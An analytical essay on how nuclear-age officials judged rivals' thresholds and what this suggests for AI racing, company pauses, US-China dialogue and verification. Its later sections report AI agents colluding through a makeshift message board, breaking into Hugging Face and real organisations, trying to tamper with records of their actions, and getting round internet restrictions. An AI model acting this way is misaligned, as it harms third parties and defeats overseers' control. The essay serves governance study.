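The true threshold was at about layer 56. The earlier forecasts were all too low, so they would have made the team cautious too soon, but they became more accurate as the pile grew. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi could predict the threshold "almost to the exact brick" days beforehand.

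The plans drawn up before construction were much less accurate. Smyth reports that the pile reached the threshold at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. A team that trusted the plans and took no measurements could therefore have crossed it by accident. Fermi's team had inserted neutron-absorbing cadmium strips well before the pile reached that height.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled the last cadmium strip out of the pile in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. After the final step it kept rising, and they let the reaction run for 28 minutes. With all the cadmium out, k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before, was only about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly once a minute. It grew this slowly because about 1 per cent of the neutrons appear after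 a delay, sometimes as long as a minute. If they had all appeared at once, with each generation taking about a thousandth of a second, the same k would have doubled the reaction about every second.

Fermi could forecast the threshold because his theory identified the critical value, he could measure the relevant quantity before reaching it, and he could approach slowly and stop between measurements. The slowness was partly deliberate. He explained in a later account, reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, that the experiment was designed to proceed slowly, while a bomb uses the same basic process as fast as possible. Growth models of AI also have a critical value, since progress accelerates when r is above 1. But estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1, and competing companies have reason to take large steps between measurements.

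The measurements also gave the government confidence to act early. Before the pile had run, the government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a $350 million plutonium plant based on the same principles. This was a gamble, but measurements in small piles had put k above 1 for months.

### The fear of a German bomb

The American scientists were in a hurry because they thought Germany might be ahead. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. He warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and was reasoning from American progress. As he and his colleagues became surer that a bomb was possible, they grew more afraid that German scientists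 had realised it first.

German scientists understood that a bomb might be possible. But at about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans concluded that building one would take an immense effort beyond their means, and they continued with a modest reactor programme. American progress therefore increased the Allies' fear of a rival that was falling further behind. In 1943 that fear led them to sabotage a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactors, although the German programme was not close to a bomb.

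Allied intelligence corrected the belief slowly. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no significant progress, partly because they could easily follow the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no factories on the necessary scale. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), replied that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final until someone had explained reports that Germany had enough raw material.

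Groves's caution was reasonable to a point. Suppose he had initially put the chance that Germany had a serious programme at 50 per cent, and thought the British had an 80 per cent chance of finding such a programme if it existed. Their failure to find one would have lowered his estimate to 17 per cent. Few people in his position would have slowed down while they saw a one-in-six chance of Hitler getting the bomb.

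Much stronger evidence came from the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories and documents. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, on the "irrefutable documentary evidence" his team found at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test. The documents showed that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research.

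The Manhattan Project continued even after Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist there to leave. In *Joseph Rotblat*, Underwood (2009) quotes him as saying that he had stayed only because the Germans might find a shortcut, and that he resigned when he learned they had given up. According to CERN Courier, few of his colleagues questioned the work, even though they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

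By then the project had other aims. Bush had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that its emphasis would shift if the target was Japan instead of Germany. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Showing that the rival is far behind may therefore not stop a race, because the people running a large project can find new reasons to continue it. The United States was also still at war with Japan, a reason to continue that a peacetime project would not have.

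### The first Soviet test, 1949

After 1945 the United States was ahead in atomic weapons and had to judge when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's estimates of that date.

| Date of the estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
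| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. As Steury observes, the estimates had become more precise but less accurate.

The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed that the Soviet Union had no high-grade uranium ore. From December 1946, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the works was making extremely pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts recognised that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They decided that the Soviet Union did not have the ore to supply them, so the programme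 must be going badly. But the Soviet Union was mining usable ore in the Urals.

The same report contained a much better forecast, which the analysts treated as a worst case. They assumed the Soviet Union had only just started a small reactor and would then match the American pace, which gave a date of January 1950. The United States had taken about 31 months to get from the Chicago reactor to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took 32 after starting its first reactor in December 1946. The analysts had the interval almost exactly right but the starting date wrong, because they could not observe the reactor. The intervals matched partly by luck, since American secrets supplied by Soviet spies sped up the work while poor ore slowed it.

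American officials recognised the crossing afterwards, from radioactive debris. A weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September picked up radioactive particles on its filters, according to Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified documents. The Air Force had been building its detection system since 1947, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 earlier alerts. Laboratories in the United States and Britain then analysed air samples, and the US Navy tested rainwater. The mixture of radioactive products dated the explosion to within a few days and showed that the bomb contained plutonium.

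The news spread unevenly inside the government. A report to President Truman on 9 September, which Foreign Policy highlights, mentioned only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the CIA's estimates office was still repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. The Soviet leaders had hoped to keep it secret and were probably stunned that the Americans could detect it.

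The test intensified a debate about preventive war that had begun while only the United States had the bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who had voiced the argument for attacking, but concludes that the idea "never got a serious hearing", mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting a war. Gentile adds that this aversion often led leaders who favoured the idea to speak cryptically. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that such thinking was surprisingly widespread among officials. Both accounts can be right, since many people considered the idea but no president adopted it.

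In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech starting a war of aggression for the sake of peace. The government disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for offering to carry out an attack if ordered. According to Time's *Background For War*, Truman muffled official discussion of the subject, though the public kept talking about it.

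The United States also had a military reason for restraint. The historian Holloway notes that a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, concluded in May 1949 that American bombers could attack seventy Soviet cities with atomic weapons and still not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had crossed the atomic threshold four years before the Soviet Union and still did not have a decisive strategic advantage.

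The mistaken estimates may even have helped keep the peace, because officials who thought they had until 1953 felt less pressure to attack in 1949. The Soviet test led the United States to arm much faster, but not to attack. Between February and April 1950 Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret plan for a huge increase in military spending. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze considered war much more likely than he had the previous autumn. NSC-68 nevertheless rejected preventive war.

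### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Some American scientists and officials responded to the Soviet test by calling for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. They included the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. Nobody knew whether such a bomb could work. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which included Fermi and was chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

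In its report of 30 October 1949, the committee estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It unanimously recommended against making that effort. Its case for restraint had several parts:

- The bomb's power had no obvious limit, so its main use would be to destroy cities and their inhabitants.
- Making its materials would take reactor capacity away from producing plutonium for atomic bombs.
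- American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one.
- If the Soviet Union did build and use one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.
- By holding back, the United States could set an example and limit how destructive war might become.

Six members wrote that no one should ever produce the weapon. Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to develop it. They thought the promise would be useful even without inspections, because a country would probably have to test the weapon and others could detect the test. The United States had just detected the Soviet test.

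Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have set the limit at a test, which rivals could see. A country could still have done all its research in secret and then broken its promise by testing, but it would have gained little as long as its rival had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. Their argument therefore did not require much trust, but it did depend on the claim that being second would not be disastrous.

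Their opponents rejected that claim. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. Strauss thought moral arguments would not restrain a government of atheists. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and decided to go ahead when the advisers said yes. He also ordered the review of American strategy that became NSC-68, as *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) recounts.

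Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's design would not work. Early the next year he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a very different one, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952, three years after the committee's report, which had given reasonable odds of success even though nobody yet knew the method. Oppenheimer later testified that the new design was so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue about whether to build it. Doubt about feasibility had left room for restraint, and the discovery removed much of that doubt.

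The Soviet Union had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. Its first thermonuclear test came in August 1953, nine months after the American one, and shocked Washington, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet bomb was much less powerful than the American one and used a different design. In late 1955 the Soviet Union tested what American analysts judged to be its first two-stage device, the type the United States had tested in 1952. The National Security Archive (2018) published an eyewitness account of that explosion. The Soviet Union was therefore either nine months or about three years behind, depending on which bomb counts as the threshold.

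Historians cannot know whether American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have worked. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and responded without falling dangerously behind. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. If both were right, the Soviet Union would not have followed the American example, but waiting would not have left the United States dangerously behind. A state that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage would find York's argument much less reassuring, because it might have no chance to respond once a rival got there first.

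### The debate over attacking China's programme

By 1963 American officials feared that a nuclear-armed China would intimidate its neighbours and take greater risks. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

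Officials considered several kinds of attack, including American air strikes, bombing by Taiwan's air force, and sabotage by agents on the ground. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against them in a 1964 study. He expected China's arsenal to remain far smaller than America's and its leaders to be cautious about using it, and concluded that the threat did not justify the political and military risks of an attack. The United States also could not be sure it had found every important site. If an attack missed some, China might still test a bomb, and the United States would have started a conflict without achieving its aim.

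In August 1964, intelligence analysts concluded from aerial and satellite photographs that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, would be ready for a nuclear test in about two months. But they thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely, because they did not believe China could have enough nuclear material. They were watching a reactor that could make plutonium, but the bomb China tested on 16 October contained enriched uranium from another plant. As in 1949, the analysts had given an estimate of the rival's materials more weight than more direct evidence, which this time came from the test site.

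On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers had decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack alone, although they would consider striking the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. They also agreed to approach the Soviet Union again about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. On 29 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon test a bomb, which made the test less of a shock.

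The worst fears proved wrong. China kept a small arsenal for decades, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Johnson's officials didn't know this would happen when they held back. They did so partly because they asked what China could do with a few bombs. They treated the test as one step in a long change rather than the moment the balance of power would collapse.

### Limits of the comparison

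A rival can collect debris from a nuclear explosion in the air thousands of kilometres away, but a company could cross the threshold of self-sustaining acceleration inside ordinary data centres without any comparable sign. Outsiders can see the company's buildings and electricity use, and sometimes its chip purchases, but the same chips can train a new system, run research agents or answer customers' questions. Pure calcium had so few other uses that it was a much clearer clue to a nuclear programme, yet analysts still dismissed it.

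A bomb also does not help to design the next bomb, but people fear that each AI system will speed up work on its successor. The United States took almost three weeks to confirm the Soviet test, and the delay changed little because the Soviet Union still had only a handful of usable weapons more than two years later. A three-week delay might matter much more during an intelligence explosion.

Historians are wary of drawing general rules from nuclear history. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, writes that good historians embrace uncertainty and context, which frustrates policymakers who want direct lessons. These five cases all concern one country, and people remember them because they were important. A different selection could give a different impression if it included, for example, Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, in which a government did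 attack a programme it feared.

The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often officials miss a threshold or how often they attack. American leaders debated preventive attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes and carried out neither. Even if those two debates were a random sample, which they are not, they would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an attack following as many as 78 per cent of such debates.

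## What AI companies and governments have done since 2025

Outsiders have to judge AI companies and governments by what they say and do in public, whereas historians can now read what American officials privately thought about the Soviet and Chinese bombs. Public statements are weak evidence of intentions, because a company that intends to race can endorse caution as easily as one that intends to hold back. Actions that involve sacrificing money or time are better evidence, because a company or government that wasn't sincere would usually avoid them.

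### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it crossed its next threshold without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Race models predict this kind of behaviour. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and none when the lead is gone. If every company adopts the rule, at most one would pause at a time, because only one can be well ahead of all the others. None would pause when several companies are level, which is when the race is most dangerous in these models.

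A related clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Sophie Williams and colleagues at GovAI observed in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (October 2025) that companies increasingly assess *marginal risk*, meaning how much a model adds to existing risk.

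This is sensible for some dangers. If anyone can already download a model that helps criminals break into computers, a company protects nobody by withholding a similar one. But risk can build up if each company measures its contribution against its rival's latest release. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster with each release, the chance is ten points higher after ten releases.

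Marginal risk is also a poor guide to loss of control. If one laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a second laboratory with an equally dangerous system raises the chance that at least one of them loses control from 10 to 19 per cent. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first, so it cannot use its rival's recklessness to justify its own.

### Pauses after incidents

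OpenAI and Anthropic held back between July and September 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking skills. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

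OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause at OpenAI in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests suggesting a critical level of cyber ability |
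| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Described 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | The three break-ins |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
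| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority |

The Associated Press instead tied the September pause to OpenAI's agents probing American government websites over the summer. On either account, the pause followed an incident. None of the five measures followed a finding that AI research was about to become self-sustaining, though the first followed a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, but this did not oblige it to pause.

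Incidents may lead to pauses more easily than thresholds do. A model that does research twice as fast is more dangerous but also more valuable, so its owner may see no reason to stop. An agent's escape from its test environment shows that its owner controls it poorly, but not that it is worth more. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, that raises the harm from losing control relative to the prize, which favours a pause.

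Tan predicted that a limited disaster would not stop a race by itself, and the summer's events partly support him. OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which the states Tan describes would not do. But OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The companies that paused lost ground to rivals, though nobody outside them can say how much. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent for a rival that keeps working during a two-week pause, and by 41 per cent during a two-month one. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably lost less. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. OpenAI had other reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into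 other people's systems faces lawsuits, regulators and worried customers, and it has to repair its controls before it can safely use those agents for its own research.

### Calls to pace the frontier

Between the August and September pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported in September that Altman agreed with Amodei's call and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said Meta had already delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch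 Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing may damage their careers, so the letter is some evidence of what they believe, but it doesn't slow any company down.

Altman's promise is more useful than general agreement because it matches a specific commitment by a rival. In a trust dilemma, matching promises help each side expect restraint from the other. However, the promise concerns evaluators, who do not limit the pace of research, and neither company promised to slow down if the other did.

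In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. If the lead is six months and China keeps working at full speed, American companies can stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year. After that the lead is gone, and they need either an agreement with China or a safe way to continue.

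Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that no lead will feel large enough, because Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. For example, they treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. The fear is partly reasonable, because public tests don't include models that companies haven't released. But Qian is right that "get ahead first" can postpone a slowdown indefinitely if nobody decides in advance when the lead is large enough.

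The ways she lists to extend the lead are pushing American AI forward faster, including through recursive self-improvement, export controls, and measures against *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. The lead is meant to allow more time for safety, but if Chinese leaders came to expect a decisive American advantage, it would also give them more reason to sabotage American projects.

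### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote OpenAI's November post, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Besides agreeing with Amodei, they proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. They also complained that OpenAI had been making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is the central uncertainty in a trust dilemma.

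To decide where the thresholds are, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text by giving each possible fragment a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that gave every correct fragment of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and has published its own progress on the measure even though it considers the figures commercially sensitive.

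Perplexity has the advantage of changing even after models reach the top score on ordinary tests, but it is harder to compare between companies. Two companies would have to test their models on the same text, which neither had used in training, and correct for the different ways their models divide text into fragments. Reinforcement learning can also make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Nobody knows which value of perplexity, if any, corresponds to the full automation of AI research, and no theory gives a critical value like the one Fermi had for his reactor.

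OpenAI proposes that permission to pass the first threshold should depend on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. A company that could no longer monitor its systems could then have to stop even if it were far from superintelligence, so the proposal depends less on finding the right threshold. OpenAI's post leaves open who would decide that a company had failed the monitorability requirement.

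### American statements and American actions

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. The Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported his promise not to hold the technology back, days after saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may work.

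Trump sounded different after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November. He told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

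Trump uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", as a new name for AI in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial". He may have meant only that the country with the better AI industry will be richer and stronger. Taken literally, though, the remark describes a race in which the first to cross a threshold takes everything. A foreign official who read it in translation could easily think Trump believed in a decisive advantage, and be afraid even if that reading was wrong.

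Chip policy is a better guide than these remarks because it affects what companies can sell. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese organisations had been able to rent in data centres abroad. The United States still allows China to buy Nvidia's H200. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls it a second-tier chip and the most advanced that China can buy.

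American conduct looks more like that of a government that sees AI as an important but ordinary industry. Such a government would protect its best products, sell the older ones and leave its companies alone. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, and also feared losing control of it, would probably sell its main rival no useful chips and watch its own laboratories closely. American policy can be explained without that expectation or fear, but it doesn't rule them out, since officials disagree with each other and the chip industry lobbies them.

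### A dialogue about incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. The two governments held a first exchange in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

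ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text announces an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". The two sides later set the date for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September exchange, and preparations for the next one went through the same trade channel, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could hold up talks on safety.

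In a speech on 10 November setting out US aims, Bessent said he hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later the presidents met in Shenzhen and, Bessent said, agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. They would also have to define a major military action and decide whether an officer's approval of a machine's recommendation within seconds is enough. The agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not limit research.

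The incident channel matters more in this race because it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe what it would need. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country is a likely trigger. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

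A channel can make things worse if a government does not know what its companies' systems are doing. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a hospital network and think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack. They expect the United States to warn them in 90 per cent of accidents, and they expect a deliberate attacker to send a false warning half the time. A warning would lower their estimate to 19 per cent, while silence would raise it to 68 per cent.

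In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, the American government could have been silent for a week because it did not know. Triolo's condition is therefore essential. Both governments should agree that silence proves nothing until companies reliably detect and report such incidents.

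The channel would also provide no warning of an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory whose research suddenly accelerated would have no incident to report unless something went wrong.

### What Chinese leaders seem to expect

Chinese official texts give little sign that China is racing towards a superintelligence threshold, although the case for racing assumes that it is. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to AI's risks and benefits and to incidents. When Trump claimed that Xi liked the name "super intelligence", the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese announcement used the term "AI". In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*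 (2026). This suggests that he takes loss of control seriously, but not necessarily that he expects a superintelligence, since the same concern could apply to autonomous weapons or the AI agents of 2026.

The specialists describe an intense but ordinary competition. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. That belief is hard to reconcile with expecting an imminent American breakthrough that nobody could match. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, asked in May what the dialogue might discuss, suggested exchanging experience on problems such as AI's effect on youth employment.

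Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Tsinghua University co-wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the possibility that AI will soon automate much of AI research. Chinese leaders could therefore get advice on the subject at home, but the researchers' involvement is not evidence that leaders have asked for it or believed it.

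China's chip purchases may be better evidence of what its leaders expect than their statements are. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders expected the race to be decided within a year or two, they would have reason to buy every good chip they could get now. Giving up computing power today to be independent in the 2030s makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest. This evidence has weaknesses, because Bessent is an interested party, Chinese companies have had other ways to get computing power, and Beijing may fear that American chips contain hidden controls.

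All of this is consistent with leaders who expect no threshold, but also with leaders who expect one and are hiding that belief, as a laggard would have strong reason to do. The chip orders make concealment less likely, because even a secret race would need computing power.

If Chinese leaders doubt that there is a superintelligence threshold, American companies may be taking risks unnecessarily, because China would have little reason to cut corners to overtake them. But Chinese leaders might change their minds. American leaders who describe AI as a winner-take-all contest while cutting off China's access to chips are giving them reasons to believe in the threshold.

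### What Chan and colleagues propose

A week after OpenAI's agent got round its restrictions, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published the fullest set of proposals so far. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so neither company has committed to the proposals.

They want governments to prepare before an explosion begins. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for returns to research. If returns stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Governments often take longer than that to negotiate a treaty.

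Their first proposal is that companies report standard figures, such as the extent of automation and the pace of progress, to governments and outside auditors. Existing laws either do not properly cover the AI systems that companies use internally or do not specify which figures to report. How this would affect a rival depends on who sees the reports. If only the American government sees them, China learns nothing about American progress but knows that the American government would notice a breakthrough early and could take control of it. That might frighten China more than the current lack of information. Publishing the figures would make them common knowledge, which an agreement would need. But publication could also help competitors, as Anthropic said when it withheld its evidence from METR's report, and in a close race it could show a competitor that is behind that it could win by cutting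 corners.

A government could publish a few rough figures and share the details only with auditors. The figures might be enough to calm a rival when progress is slow, but they would be least reassuring near a threshold, when reassurance matters most and the threshold's position is in doubt.

Because a report is only as reliable as the people who write it, Chan and colleagues also suggest placing auditors inside companies. They compare this with American nuclear inspectors and the federal office that supervises banks. An embedded auditor could see experiments that never appear in a report and notice if a company changed its definitions to make automation look slower. A supervisor's access would be based on law, unlike METR's access to Anthropic. But foreign governments have little reason to trust American auditors, and American companies have good reason to fear letting Chinese auditors in.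 Auditors from both countries might jointly confirm a short list of facts without seeing the underlying code, but they would first have to agree on which facts matter.

The third measure is a limit on how much AI capabilities may grow in a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a speed limit in their summary. It has a large advantage over a rule about superintelligence, because nobody has to know where the threshold is. It also addresses the cause of the commitment problem, because if both sides kept to the limit, the laggard would have no sudden shift to fear. Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead on the Epoch index and both sides gain 14 points a year. If automation doubles the leader's pace, its lead grows to 21 points within a year. If a limit holds both sides to 14 points, the lead stays at 7.

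Companies could evade such a limit by improving abilities the index does not measure. They might also exceed it by accident, since OpenAI discovered Astra's hacking ability only after building the model. A limit that bound only American companies would use up their lead, which is why Amodei ties the pace to the size of the gap.

Governments should also clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for mutual sabotage is also meant to deter this. A rival that knows what would provoke a response is less likely to provoke one by mistake. But if a government states a limit, the leading country also learns how far it can safely go, and if the government then fails to enforce that limit, others will find its next warning harder to believe. The government would also have to detect the scale-up, which is hard from outside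 a data centre.

Chan and colleagues also recommend that some automated research take place on networks with no connection to the outside world, to prevent AI systems from escaping or being stolen by spies. This makes loss of control less likely, but it also deprives a rival of information from spying that might have reassured it. They also want governments to be able to pause particular research tasks inside a data centre. Such a switch would make a promise to stop more believable, but it would tempt a rival's hackers, who could use it to halt the leader's work.

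Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except a favourite, and that slower progress would delay benefits such as new medicines. Such favouritism would also damage cooperation with other countries. If American rules slowed Anthropic but not a company close to the president, China would see an attempt to choose the winner and would have no reason to treat the rules as restraint.

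### How good verification would have to be

Their last main proposal is to develop ways of checking compliance before anyone signs an agreement. Tools built in advance would help most if both sides already had reason to want restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a trust dilemma, each side must still believe that the other will hold back, and in a prisoner's dilemma, each side must also expect to be caught if it cheats.

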